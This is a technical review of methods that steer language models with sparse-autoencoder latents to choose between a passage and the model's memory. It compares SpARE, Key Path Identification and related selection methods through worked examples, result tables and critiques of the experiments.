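To get examples of both choices for SpARE, Zhao and colleagues first ran each model without steering on prompts whose passage conflicted with its memory, then grouped the cases by whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. Every case involves a conflict, so a difference in the model's internal states between the groups should reflect the choice and not just the presence of a conflict. But the questions also differ between the groups. If models rely on memory more often for well-known facts, for example, some latents might track how well known the answer is.

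For each case, the SAE encodes the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce the first token of its answer. Averaging the activation values within each group gives two mean vectors, $\bar z_C$ for context and $\bar z_M$ for memory. (The averages give more weight to cases in which the model was confident, which helped slightly.)

Most active latents on a given prompt have to do with its subject matter or wording and not with the choice. To find the relevant ones, SpARE scores each latent by its mutual information with the answer, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

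$$I(Z_i; Y) = \sum_{z}\ \sum_{y \in \{C, M\}} P(z, y)\, \log \frac{P(z, y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

$Z_i$ is the activation value of latent $i$, and $Y$ is the source the model used. The score is zero when the two are independent. As an invented example, suppose there are equal numbers of context and memory cases, and a latent is either on or off. If it is on in 80% of the context cases and 20% of the memory cases, its score is 0.28 bits, out of a maximum of 1. If the shares are 55% and 45%, the score is only 0.007 bits. Real activation values are continuous, so Zhao and colleagues estimated the scores with a standard routine from a Python library.

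Next, SpARE ranks the latents in each layer from the highest score to the lowest and keeps the top $k$, where $k$ is the smallest number whose scores add up to a share $K$ of the layer's total:

$$k = \min\Big\{ m : \sum_{i=1}^{m} I_{(i)} \ \ge\ K \sum_{j=1}^{n} I_{(j)} \Big\}$$

Here $I_{(1)}$ is the highest score, $I_{(2)}$ the next highest, and so on. The researchers tried values of $K$ between 0.01 and 0.1 and chose 0.07 for Llama 3 8B, 0.06 for Llama 2 7B and 0.01 for Gemma 2 9B.

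Finally, selected latents with a higher average activation in the context cases count as context latents, and the rest count as memory latents. For Gemma 2 9B, the published list contains 163 memory latents and 238 context latents, spread over six layers with 131,072 latents each. These are about 0.05% of the latents in those layers.

That is a small fraction, but 401 latents are a lot for something described as a small set. They probably represent fewer than 401 distinct features, because the residual stream carries information from layer to layer and each layer has its own SAE. One property that persists from layer 23 to layer 25 could therefore appear as three latents.

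The size of the set also depends on $K$, which the researchers chose for its steering performance. If every latent in a Gemma layer had the same score, it would take about 1,300 of them to reach 1% of the total. SpARE needed between 55 and 107, so the selected latents score on average 12 to 24 times as high as the layer's mean. The other 99% of the total belongs to latents outside the set. Much of that may be estimation noise added up over more than 130,000 latents, or several latents carrying the same information, but the cut-off still does not mark a natural boundary between latents involved in the choice and latents that are not.

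### The edit

SpARE stores two target vectors, $z_C$ for context and $z_M$ for memory. $z_C$ contains each context latent's average value over the context cases, $z_M$ contains each memory latent's average value over the memory cases, and all other entries in both vectors are zero.

Suppose that the user wants the model to answer from memory. On a new prompt, the SAE encodes the stream at the last token as $z$. SpARE then calculates how much of each context latent to remove and how much of each memory latent to add:

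$$z_i^- = \min(z_i,\ z_{C,i}), \qquad z_i^+ = \max(z_{M,i} - z_i,\ 0)$$

The minimum ensures that SpARE never removes more of a latent than is there. The maximum ensures that it only tops up a memory latent to its target, and adds nothing if the latent is already above it. Writing $g$ for the SAE's decoder, the edited stream is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\big(g(z^+) - g(z^-)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. To steer towards the passage, one swaps $z_C$ and $z_M$. The decoder adds an offset $b$ to everything it decodes, but the offset occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

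$$g(z^+) - g(z^-) = \Big(b + \sum_i z_i^+ d_i\Big) - \Big(b + \sum_i z_i^- d_i\Big) = \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)\, d_i$$

So the edit adds a weighted sum of the selected latents' decoder directions and nothing else.

An example with two context latents and one memory latent shows how this works. The numbers are invented.

| | Context latent A | Context latent B | Memory latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation value on this prompt, $z$ | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
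| Context target, $z_C$ | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Memory target, $z_M$ | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Removed, $z^-$ | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Added, $z^+$ | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Let the decoder directions be (1, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0) for B and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for the memory latent, and let the offset be (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Decoding the removed part gives (2.5, 0.9, 0.5), and decoding the added part gives (0.5, 1.1, 1.3). The difference is (−2.0, 0.2, 0.8), which is also what one gets by leaving the offset out. If the stream was (3.4, 1.2, 1.0) and $\alpha$ is 1.8, the edited stream is

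$$(3.4,\ 1.2,\ 1.0) + 1.8\,(-2.0,\ 0.2,\ 0.8) = (-0.2,\ 1.56,\ 2.44)$$

Steering the same prompt towards the passage would remove 0.5 of the memory latent and add 0.6 of latent B. It would not change latent A, which is already above its target. The latents that steering changes therefore differ from prompt to prompt.

The limits hold exactly only when $\alpha$ is 1. In the example, SpARE subtracts 1.8 × 2.0 = 3.6 from latent A, although that latent's activation was only 3.0, and it raises the memory latent by 1.8, although that latent was only 1.0 short of its target. Zhao and colleagues chose strengths above 1 for every model: 2 for Llama 3 8B, 2.2 for Llama 2 7B, and, for Gemma 2 9B, 1.8 towards memory and 3 towards the passage. SpARE therefore pushes the selected latents past their usual values, as the single-latent experiments did, though less drastically than clamping at ten times the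 maximum. At any strength, SpARE still removes nothing from an inactive latent, because the amount to remove is zero and multiplying it by $\alpha$ doesn't change that.

SpARE makes its edits only at the last token of the prompt, in layers 13 to 16 of Llama 3 8B, layers 12 to 15 of Llama 2 7B, and layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

### How well it works

Zhao and colleagues compared SpARE with seven other ways of controlling whether a model relies on its memory or its context. Three of them help us judge the role of the latents.

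ActAdd works directly on the residual stream. It takes the average hidden state of the context cases, subtracts that of the memory cases, and adds or subtracts the difference. It uses the same kind of labelled cases as SpARE but no SAE. CAD, a form of contrastive decoding, leaves the model's internals alone and compares its predictions with and without the passage. With $c$ for the passage, $x$ for the question and $y$ for the next token, it scores each token by

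$$(1 + \alpha)\,\log P(y \mid c, x) - \alpha\,\log P(y \mid x)$$

A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the passage's influence and a negative one counteracts it. The in-context method replaces the three neutral examples in the prompt with examples in which the passage conflicts with memory. Their answers either all follow the passage or all follow memory.

The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the wanted one, averaged over five choices of prompt examples.

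| Method | NQSwap, Llama 3 8B | NQSwap, Llama 2 7B | NQSwap, Gemma 2 9B | Macnoise, Llama 3 8B | Macnoise, Llama 2 7B | Macnoise, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers from memory** | | | | | | |
| No control | 26.6 | 22.2 | 26.3 | 19.0 | 22.4 | 17.1 |
| ActAdd | 37.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 | 26.2 | 27.5 | 29.8 |
| CAD | 33.7 | 31.2 | 41.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| In-context examples | 43.7 | 31.7 | 43.1 | 29.5 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
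| SpARE | 47.5 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 35.5 |
| **Answers from the passage** | | | | | | |
| No control | 42.7 | 41.7 | 46.0 | 69.4 | 62.4 | 59.3 |
| ActAdd | 51.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| CAD | 65.7 | 54.7 | 63.1 | 78.7 | 70.1 | 64.1 |
| In-context examples | 73.4 | 63.3 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| SpARE | 77.7 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

SpARE has the highest average in all twelve columns, counting both directions, but some of the margins are small. On NQSwap, Gemma 2 9B gave the memory answer to 44.1% of questions with SpARE and 43.1% with in-context examples, and the result for in-context examples varied by 3.6 points depending on the examples. SpARE's advantage over ActAdd is much larger, at 22 to 27 points when steering towards the passage on NQSwap. The comparison with ActAdd is the most informative about the SAE, but the methods also differ in other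 ways. SpARE adapts its edit to each prompt and edits four or six layers at once, while ActAdd adds the same vector to every prompt.

Steering towards the passage is easier than steering towards memory. SpARE gained 23 to 35 points when steering towards the passage and 12 to 22 when steering towards memory. Even with SpARE, no model gave the memory answer to more than half of the questions. A gain also doesn't necessarily mean that the model switched sources. Without steering, about 31% of Llama 3 8B's answers on NQSwap matched neither source, so some of the improvement could have come from changing those answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore also looked only at questions on which the unsteered model had used the source they were steering away from. SpARE again did better than contrastive decoding and the other activation-editing methods. When the model was already using the desired source,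 SpARE disturbed its answers about as little as the in-context examples did.

As a baseline, Zhao and colleagues used the task vector, replacing the whole hidden state with the average from the context or memory cases. On Macnoise, this led Llama 2 7B to answer from the passage 86.9% of the time, almost as often as with SpARE's selected latents (87.3%). On NQSwap, it did so only 38.3% of the time, less often than with no control.

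Other researchers have since controlled the same choice with SAE latents. *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) identified some latents associated with whether the model uses the passage or its memory, and others associated with whether it answers or declines. Changing these latents altered the attention patterns of the heads that retrieve information from the text.

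### Ablations

SpARE removes some latents, adds others, and adjusts how much it removes and adds based on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues dropped each of these three steps in turn and tested the result on NQSwap.

When they added all of $z_M$ and subtracted all of $z_C$ (or the reverse) regardless of the prompt, the results were close to those without steering. In the worked example, this version would subtract 1.0 from latent B, whose activation was only 0.4. On other prompts it would subtract latents that were not active at all. ActAdd also applies a fixed vector, yet it did have an effect on Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. Choosing the right latents was evidently not enough. Much of SpARE's success depends on scaling the edit to what is active on the prompt, which is relevant to whether a combination of latents is more than a single direction.

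Removing the unwanted latents without adding the others reduced accuracy to zero for both answers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SpARE effectively removes the features behind the original behaviour. That may be right, but if these latents carried only the choice of source, one might expect the model to fall back on the other source. The removed latents may also do something that both kinds of answer require, or the subtraction may have pushed the residual stream so far from its usual range that the model could no longer answer. The result shows that the latents matter at this point in the computation, but it does not show that they select the source.

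Adding the wanted latents without removing the others gave worse results than no steering. So neither adding nor removing latents works alone, at least with these latents and steering strengths.

### Layers and examples

When Zhao and colleagues edited one layer at a time, middle layers gave the most control in both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. (They did not try other layers in Llama 2 7B, because no public SAEs existed for it and training one took about 300 GPU hours per layer.) They had trained a probe to detect from the residual stream whether the passage contradicts the model's memory, and it was also most accurate in the middle layers.

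They take this to agree with work on task vectors, which also have their greatest effect in middle layers. The match is loose, because Todd and colleagues added their function vectors about a third of the way through each model, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J. SpARE edits Llama 2 7B at layers 12 to 15 of 32, and Gemma 2 9B more than halfway through. One possible explanation is that a model has to read the passage and recall its own answer before it can choose between them.

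Zhao and colleagues also examined how an edit at layer 15 affects the rest of Llama 3 8B. Steering towards memory immediately made the conflict harder for the probe to detect, and steering towards the passage made it easier. From layer 19 on, steering towards the passage also concentrated more of the stream's size in a few extreme entries, while steering towards memory had the opposite effect. Without steering, the stream is also more concentrated when the model answers from the passage than when it answers from memory. This suggests that the edit puts the model into a state similar to the one it is in when it uses the same source without steering, rather than only changing the words it produces. Why the two states differ in concentration remains unexplained.

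SpARE needs little data, though Zhao and colleagues conclude that it takes at least 128 examples to work well. Control improved as they increased the number of examples for estimating mutual information from 8 to 128, and only slightly after that. Using fewer than 64 examples to compute the target values brought no improvement.

### What the experiments leave untested

The results show that changing a few hundred latents together can shift a model's answers toward either its memory or its context. This supports the hypothesis as worded, but it does not show that the function requires a set of latents, or this particular set.

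To judge that, we would want to know how well the best single latent, or the best five, can steer the model. Zhao and colleagues don't report this baseline. Their search over $K$ varied the size of the set, but they give only the best values, so we can't tell whether control builds up gradually as latents are added or comes almost entirely from the first few.

The paper also has no control with random latents, although Ferrando and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues both included one in their studies of single latents. Editing a random set of the same size at the same strength would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at a sensitive point. This gap is less serious because disturbance alone might weaken one answer, but it is unlikely to raise the memory answer when applied in one direction and the passage's answer when applied in the other. A better control would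 use latents that were about as active on these prompts but had low mutual information with the choice.

Mutual information measures correlation, so a latent with a high score could help make the choice between memory and context or merely reflect it. The model may already have made that choice by the last token of the prompt, deep in the network, and a latent might be active there because the model is about to copy a name from the passage. Scoring the latents one by one also ignores how they interact. The steering results show that the set as a whole has a causal effect, but not which latents contribute to it.

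The experiments also do not show what the individual latents respond to. Zhao and colleagues list the selected Gemma latents by number and note that readers could look them up in a public database, but they do not interpret them. Each latent might have one clear meaning, such as a passage that contradicts a known fact, or none might. SpARE therefore provides no evidence against the claim that individual latents have single meanings.

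The setting is also narrow, because the questions have short factual answers and the model always has exactly two sources to choose from. Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work for questions that require several steps of reasoning, or for long answers. In practice, a user may also want the model to combine the two sources, or to choose the more reliable one itself.

The lack of a single-latent baseline turned out to be the most important gap. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B with individual latents chosen by SpARE's criterion. Most had weak effects, but a few worked better than the whole set.

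## Does knowledge selection need the whole set?

Zhang and colleagues ran the single-latent test in layers 30 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, two of the six layers that SpARE edits. They considered only context latents, which are more active when the model answers from the passage. SpARE may select more than 50 of these in one layer, but the researchers steered with one at a time on 200 development questions and counted how often the model switched from answering from memory to answering from the passage.

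Mutual information poorly predicted which latents would outperform the whole set. In layer 30, weak latents ranked above the most effective one. This helps explain why SpARE's set is so large. The method takes latents in rank order, starting from the top, so it can include a strong but low-ranked latent only by also including the weak ones above it.

The paper's explanation is that latents influence one another. Suppose a strong latent activates several others in later layers whenever it is active. These others will then be active on the same prompts and share much of its mutual information with the choice, even if changing them barely affects the answer. Zhang and colleagues call such latents redundant and argue that steering with them adds noise.

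### Finding the key latents

Their method, Key Path Identification (KPI), tries to separate the strong latents from these by-products. It starts with the ten context latents in each layer that have the highest mutual information. For Gemma 2 9B, they used layers 18 to 36, which gives 190 candidates. KPI steers with each candidate $u$ alone on ten questions, and measures how much this raises every latent $v$ in the same layer and in later ones:

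$$\bar\Delta_{u \to v} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big( a_v^{(u)}(x) - a_v(x) \big)$$

$D$ is the set of questions, $a_v(x)$ is the activation of $v$ on question $x$ without steering, and $a_v^{(u)}(x)$ is its activation while KPI steers with $u$. In each layer, KPI takes the five latents whose activations rise the most and draws an arrow from $u$ to each one that is also a candidate. It then ranks the candidates by their number of incoming arrows.

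In an invented example, latents A, B, C and D are in layers 24, 26, 27 and 28. Steering with A raises B and D, and steering with either B or C raises D. If each effect is drawn as an arrow, D has three incoming arrows, B has one, and A and C have none. The idea is that the effects of many latents converge on D, while A and C are either redundant or work by activating D.

Counting arrows favours candidates in late layers, because steering cannot affect earlier layers. A candidate in layer 20 can have arrows from at most 30 candidates, while one in layer 36 can have them from all 190. KPI therefore also tests behaviour by steering with each of the top-ranked latents alone on 200 questions. The layer of the most effective latent becomes the key layer. The final set consists of top-ranked latents in the key layer and earlier layers. KPI drops those in later layers because steering at the key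 layer already affects everything after it.

To steer, KPI adds the decoder directions of all these latents at the last token of the prompt. It scales each direction by a fixed multiple of that latent's highest recorded activation.

The arrows are fairly stable. When Zhang and colleagues drew them from 200 questions instead of ten, 73% of the top 15 latents stayed the same in Gemma 2 9B and 87% in Llama 3 8B.

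### Fewer latents, better steering

In Gemma 2 9B, the key layer was 28. KPI selected eleven latents for NQSwap and eight for Macnoise, all in layers 23 to 28. Six latents were selected for both data sets. SpARE's published list for this model has 238 context latents.

The upper part of the table gives the percentage of answers that followed the passage on questions where the unsteered model had answered from memory. The lower part gives accuracy on questions where the passage and the model's memory agree, so steering should change nothing.

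| | NQSwap, Llama 3 8B | NQSwap, Llama 3.1 8B | NQSwap, Gemma 2 9B | Macnoise, Llama 3 8B | Macnoise, Llama 3.1 8B | Macnoise, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents used by KPI | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| **Conflict** | | | | | | |
| No steering | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| SpARE | 68.8 | 48.8 | 69.5 | 55.7 | 54.3 | 43.0 |
| KPI | 72.8 | 50.7 | 79.3 | 63.8 | 58.5 | 75.8 |
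| **No conflict** | | | | | | |
| No steering | 99.8 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SpARE | 88.2 | 84.5 | 76.8 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 95.3 |
| KPI | 95.0 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 95.5 |

KPI did better than SpARE in every column. Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18%, which is about 10 percentage points. More than half of the total gain across the six columns comes from Gemma on Macnoise, and the average gain in the other five is 5.6 points. For Llama 3 8B on NQSwap, the gain is 4 points, no larger than the variation between KPI's own runs.

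The difference in side effects is more impressive. With SpARE's NQSwap settings, Gemma got almost a quarter of the no-conflict questions wrong, even though the right answer was both in the passage and in Gemma's memory. With KPI it got fewer than 1% wrong. The same settings lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 62.6% to 55.4% with SpARE and to 61.6% with KPI. Many of SpARE's latents, or the size of its changes to them, evidently affect more than whether Gemma uses the passage or its memory.

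KPI's latents also worked on a type of passage that was not used to choose them. FaithEval is a test set whose passages support counterfactual answers in more complex ways than swapping a name. Without steering, Llama 3 8B followed these passages 51.7% of the time. With the NQSwap settings, KPI raised this to 58.1%, while SpARE lowered it to 22.4%.

KPI only adds latents. When Zhao and colleagues also added latents without removing any, the results were worse than with no steering. So with a better choice of context latents, one can steer towards the passage without changing the memory latents, which make up about 40% of SpARE's set for Gemma.

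The eight latents that KPI chose for Gemma switched more answers together than any of them did alone, so these results don't show that one latent is enough.

### What the key latents do

To learn how the latents change the answer, Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention the model pays to the answer's tokens in the passage. Steering Gemma with the key latent in layer 28 increased this attention in most attention heads of the next important layer. Another latent in layer 28, with relatively high mutual information but little effect on answers, produced smaller increases and more decreases.

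A strong latent in layer 24 had a delayed effect. In the next layer, many heads attended less to the answer, but by the later key layer most attended to it more. This fits the idea that some latents work indirectly, by activating others closer to where the selection happens.

The researchers also searched other layers for latents whose decoder directions resemble the key latent's. Neighbouring layers contained very similar ones, and both the resemblance and the steering effect declined with distance. Adding the key latent's own direction in earlier layers steered the model about as well as adding it in layer 28. They estimate that the pattern this latent represents forms and acts mainly in layers 26 to 29.

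Like SpARE's large set, KPI's small sets may therefore count one property several times in neighbouring layers. Adding a direction to the residual stream also tends to raise the activation of any later latent with a similar direction. A latent may therefore have many incoming arrows partly because earlier layers contain many near-copies of it, rather than because different computations converge on it.

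### Weighing the comparison with SpARE

KPI and SpARE edit different layers as well as different numbers of latents, so the gap between their scores doesn't cleanly measure redundancy. SpARE does not edit layer 28 of Gemma. In Llama 3.1 8B, KPI steers between layers 18 and 23, while SpARE steers in layers 13 to 16. Zhang and colleagues attribute SpARE's low score with Gemma on Macnoise, where KPI has its greatest advantage, to the choice of layers.

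Unlike SpARE, KPI also tests latents by steering with them before selecting a set. That test alone might account for much of the improvement. Comparing KPI's set with a same-sized set of the latents that have the best individual effects would show what the graph adds, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

The test in layers 30 and 31 is better evidence of redundancy, since the single latents and the full set come from the same list. But the interventions differed in strength. When testing single latents in Gemma, Zhang and colleagues added twice the latent's highest recorded activation. SpARE adds three times the amount needed to raise each latent to its average value in the context cases. A latent's average on these prompts is probably well below its highest value in a large body of text, so a single latent may have outperformed the set partly because its activation was increased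 more.

Differences in dose also complicate the finding that eight latents beat any one of them. Each latent received 0.9 times its highest value when used with the others and 2 times that value when used alone, but the eight doses still add up to about 313, compared with 177 for the largest single dose. A larger dose of one latent would probably not have closed the gap, because the researchers had tuned the single dose on development questions and found that too strong a dose makes steering less effective.

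A more basic limitation is that they steered only towards the passage, which is the easier direction. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports that copying is easier to induce than recall. *MemToC* (2026) applied SpARE's recipe to conflicts between a model's memory and the output of a software tool. Steering towards the tool changed the outcome by up to 35 percentage points, but steering towards memory never gained more than 5, regardless of the strength, layers, number of latents or SAE. Strong steering towards memory often made the model stop following the tool without returning to its remembered answer. A few latents may be enough to make a model copy from its context, but KPI's results do not show whether a few would also make it answer from memory.

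The figures also cannot be compared directly with those in the original SpARE paper. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered from memory despite the passage, which is why the scores without steering are close to zero. They used a language model, Qwen3-14B, to judge the answers and told it to reject only those highly different from the expected one. In the original paper, Zhao and colleagues used all the conflict questions and required an exact match. For Gemma on NQSwap, they report that SpARE raised the score from 46.0% to 73.8%, while Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 0.7% to 69.5%. KPI's 79.3% is comparable to Zhang and colleagues' figures.

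KPI shows that about ten latents are sufficient to steer the model towards the passage. To find out whether the model also needs them when it follows a passage without steering, one would have to ablate them. Even ablation might not settle the question. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may have several circuits for the same job, so it could go on working after one is disabled.

### Are the remaining latents noise?

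A latent can be redundant because it does nothing useful or because it repeats what another latent does. The distinction matters for the set hypothesis because, in the second case, the function would still be spread over many similar latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) offers some evidence that latents repeat one another.

They tested SpARE's ranking and three others on knowledge conflicts, controlling sentiment and making text less toxic. As they increased the number of latents from 100 to 1,500, steering generally improved quickly at first, then levelled off or got worse. They also kept the top 50 latents and added 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of the 32 sets made this way steered better than the top 100. Both results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' view that a latent's rank is an unreliable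 guide to its usefulness.

Their explanation is different, however. An SAE often splits one concept into several similar latents, and some of these may have low scores even though they steer well. Liu and colleagues therefore choose a core of high-scoring latents and add the ones whose decoder directions are most similar to it, giving less weight to those that are less similar. For reducing toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, they compared several versions of this with SpARE's ranking:

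| Latents used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| SpARE's usual selection | 70.4% |
| Core only | 68.6% |
| Core plus random latents from the candidate pool | 69.1% |
| Ten times as many latents | 69.1% |
| Core plus similar latents | 71.6% |

The core did worse without its neighbours, and random latents were not a good substitute for them. The core plus its neighbours also did best with the three other rankings. The neighbours seem to help, although the differences are only a few points. On knowledge conflicts in the same model, adding neighbours raised SpARE's success rate only from 59.8% to 60.1%.

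The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. KPI discards most of SpARE's latents, but those it keeps may include near-copies of one another from neighbouring layers. Liu and colleagues deliberately add near-copies. In both cases, using a group of latents that push the residual stream in similar directions helps, while using a long list of latents that happen to correlate with the behaviour hurts.

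### What scoring one latent at a time can miss

SpARE scores each latent separately, and KPI starts with the highest-scoring latents. Both methods could miss a set of latents that completely determines the choice. The simplest example is an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose latents A and B are each on in half of all prompts, independently of each other, and the model answers from the passage when exactly one is on.

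| A | B | Share of prompts | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | ¼ | memory |
| off | on | ¼ | passage |
| on | off | ¼ | passage |
| on | on | ¼ | memory |

Someone who knows only that A is on learns nothing, because the model then uses the passage half of the time, just as it does when A is off. Each of the four combinations of A's state and the source $Y$ has a probability of ¼, which is exactly what one would expect if they were independent:

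$$I(A; Y) = 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \log_2 \frac{1/4}{1/2 \times 1/2} = 0$$

The same is true of B. But someone who knows the state of both latents knows the source for certain:

$$I(A, B; Y) = 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \log_2 \frac{1/4}{1/4 \times 1/2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

SpARE would rank both latents at the bottom. Scoring pairs of latents would find them, but a Gemma layer with 131,072 latents has about 8.6 billion pairs, and with a few hundred examples, many pairs would score highly by chance.

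Steering with A alone, however, would show that A matters. When the model answers from memory, A and B are either both off or both on. Turning A on would switch the answer if both were off and change nothing if both were on, so it would convert half of the memory answers. KPI would never include this test, because A would not be among its candidates. And if a method selected both latents and raised them together, a prompt with both off would become one with both on, and the model would still answer from memory.

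An exact exclusive or is an extreme case, and none of these studies has found one in knowledge selection. But their methods were very unlikely to detect one, so their results are weak evidence about whether such combinations exist.

Steering one latent at a time can also miss effects, because other latents may compensate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, describe three latents in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, that relate to philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left the model able to write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When the researchers suppressed all three at the same strength, some answers kept their sentence structure but had placeholders where the content should be.

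Suppressing three latents together also changes the residual stream more than suppressing one, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen included controls that distorted it by the same amount. A strict test for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 answers with the three latents suppressed and 6 of 2,400 with random directions. Suppressing the philosophy latent alone at twice the strength produced yet another kind of output. The size of the distortion therefore does not alone explain the failure, though the failure affected only about a tenth of the answers.

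SpARE's weak latents could likewise have little effect individually but more as a group. A direct test would be to remove the few strong latents and steer with the rest. Zhang and colleagues do not report this test.

### Other ways to choose the latents

Several other methods choose latents by different statistics. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called steering target atoms, which compares safe and unsafe answers to the same questions. It keeps a latent only if the safe answers activate it more strongly on average and more often, each by a set margin. The frequency condition excludes latents whose average is high only because of a few extreme values.

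In the base version of Gemma 2 9B, this raised the average safety score on two tests from 60.0% to 83.5%. Steering with the difference between average hidden states, without an SAE, reached 79.9%, so selecting latents accounted for only a small part of the gain. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the method did poorly on knowledge conflicts, switching 31.7% of Gemma's NQSwap answers.

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) correlates each latent's activation during answer generation with whether the answer is correct. One version steers with the single latent that has the highest correlation, and another uses the highest from each layer. A third tests the second version's latents by steering and keeps only those that improve results.

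The number of latents needed depended on the task. In Gemma 2 2B, the single best latent left the refusal rate on harmful requests unchanged at 46.6%, while one latent per layer raised it to 73.8%. On GSM8K, the single latent barely changed accuracy, while one latent per layer lowered the average from 54.4% to 40.3%, with very large differences between runs. Pruning by intervention improved accuracy on ambiguous questions about social groups from 62.1% to 66.0% but reduced the refusal rate to 66.1%.

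Cho and colleagues also ran the same procedure with SpARE's mutual information in place of correlation, and the choice of statistic made a fairly small difference. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlation scored 55.5% and mutual information 55.0%. On the ambiguous questions, mutual information scored 64.8% and correlation 62.1%.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) comes closest to choosing latents as a set. Its method represents a collection of texts by how often each latent is active in it, and looks for a steering vector that would bring these frequencies closer to those of a target collection. It adds latents one by one. Before each addition, it recalculates the best amounts for the latents it already has, so a candidate that would only repeat their effect offers little improvement. SpARE does not account for this overlap.

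But the distance it tries to reduce is still a sum over individual latents. If $p_{A,i}$ and $p_{B,i}$ are the frequencies of latent $i$ in collections $A$ and $B$, and $H_b$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable, the distance is

$$J(A, B) = \sum_i \Big[ H_b\Big(\frac{p_{A,i} + p_{B,i}}{2}\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2} H_b(p_{A,i}) - \tfrac{1}{2} H_b(p_{B,i}) \Big]$$

In the exclusive-or example, each latent is on in half of the passage cases and half of the memory cases, so each contributes zero. The method accounts for how latents overlap during steering, but not for the information they carry in combination.

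Morise also examined the ten most influential latents from a simpler variant of the method, which had steered Llama 3.1 8B towards harmless answers. Four responded to dangerous content or to phrases that signal compliance or refusal. The other six were not directly related to safety and responded to phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing".

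## Is a combination of features anything more than one direction?

However a method chooses its latents, it steers by adding their decoder directions to the residual stream, and the later layers receive only the total. If the weights $w_i$ are the same for every prompt, a whole set $S$ in one layer amounts to a single vector:

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, d_i = h + v$$

Suppose the stream has two entries, and latents A and B have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding 2 of A and 1 of B gives $v$ = (2.6, 0.8). A single latent with direction (0.956, 0.294) and an activation of 2.72 would add the same vector. So would adding 2.6 of A and 0.8 of another latent with direction (0, 1). The model behaves identically in all three cases. Its later layers are non-linear, so the combined effect of A and B on the answer may differ from the sum of their separate effects, but that is true of any two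 parts we divide $v$ into.

A fixed set in one layer is therefore one direction described in parts. KPI, for example, adds a fixed amount of each latent it selects, so within any one layer it adds a single vector. Describing a direction in parts can be useful, because the parts may have meanings that are hard to see in the total. But such a description is not evidence that the model uses a set, since an SAE has enough latents to describe almost any vector in many ways.

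For the set hypothesis to say more than this, at least one of the following has to be true:

- The weights depend on the prompt, and not only in their overall size.
- Different members of the set are active in different contexts, so that the set covers cases that no single member covers.
- The edits fall in several layers, and the model responds to one edit before it receives the next.
- The latents together represent something that varies along more than one dimension.

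One direction is enough if the edits for different prompts differ only in overall size. For example, if the edit uses 2 of A and 1 of B on one prompt, and 4 of A and 2 of B on another, the second edit is twice as long but points the same way. If the edit uses only A on one prompt and only B on another, the two edits point 53° apart, and no single direction could replace both.

### What SpARE's clipping adds

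SpARE limits each change by how active the latent already is, so its edits do differ in direction from prompt to prompt, and it makes them in four or six layers. What matters is whether these differences contribute to the steering. The main evidence that they do is the version of SpARE that ignored the prompt and had almost no effect. But this version also changed the size of the edit. Because activation values are never negative,

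$$\min(z_i,\ z_{C,i}) \le z_{C,i}, \qquad \max(z_{M,i} - z_i,\ 0) \le z_{M,i}$$

SpARE uses the left-hand sides and the fixed version uses the right-hand sides, so the fixed version changes every latent by at least as much as SpARE does. In the earlier example with two context latents and one memory latent, SpARE's edit before scaling was (−2.0, 0.2, 0.8). The fixed edit would be (−2.0, −0.1, 1.2), which is 8% longer and points 12° away. The difference can be much larger when most of the selected latents are inactive. If only ten of sixty context latents are active on a prompt, SpARE reduces only those ten, while the fixed version subtracts all sixty.

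Zhao and colleagues tuned the strength of SpARE but do not report tuning the fixed version separately, so the fixed version may have failed because its edit was too strong. A fairer test would average SpARE's actual edits over many prompts, add that average to every prompt, and tune its strength. One could also measure how much of the variation between the edits lies along a single direction, but the paper reports neither result.

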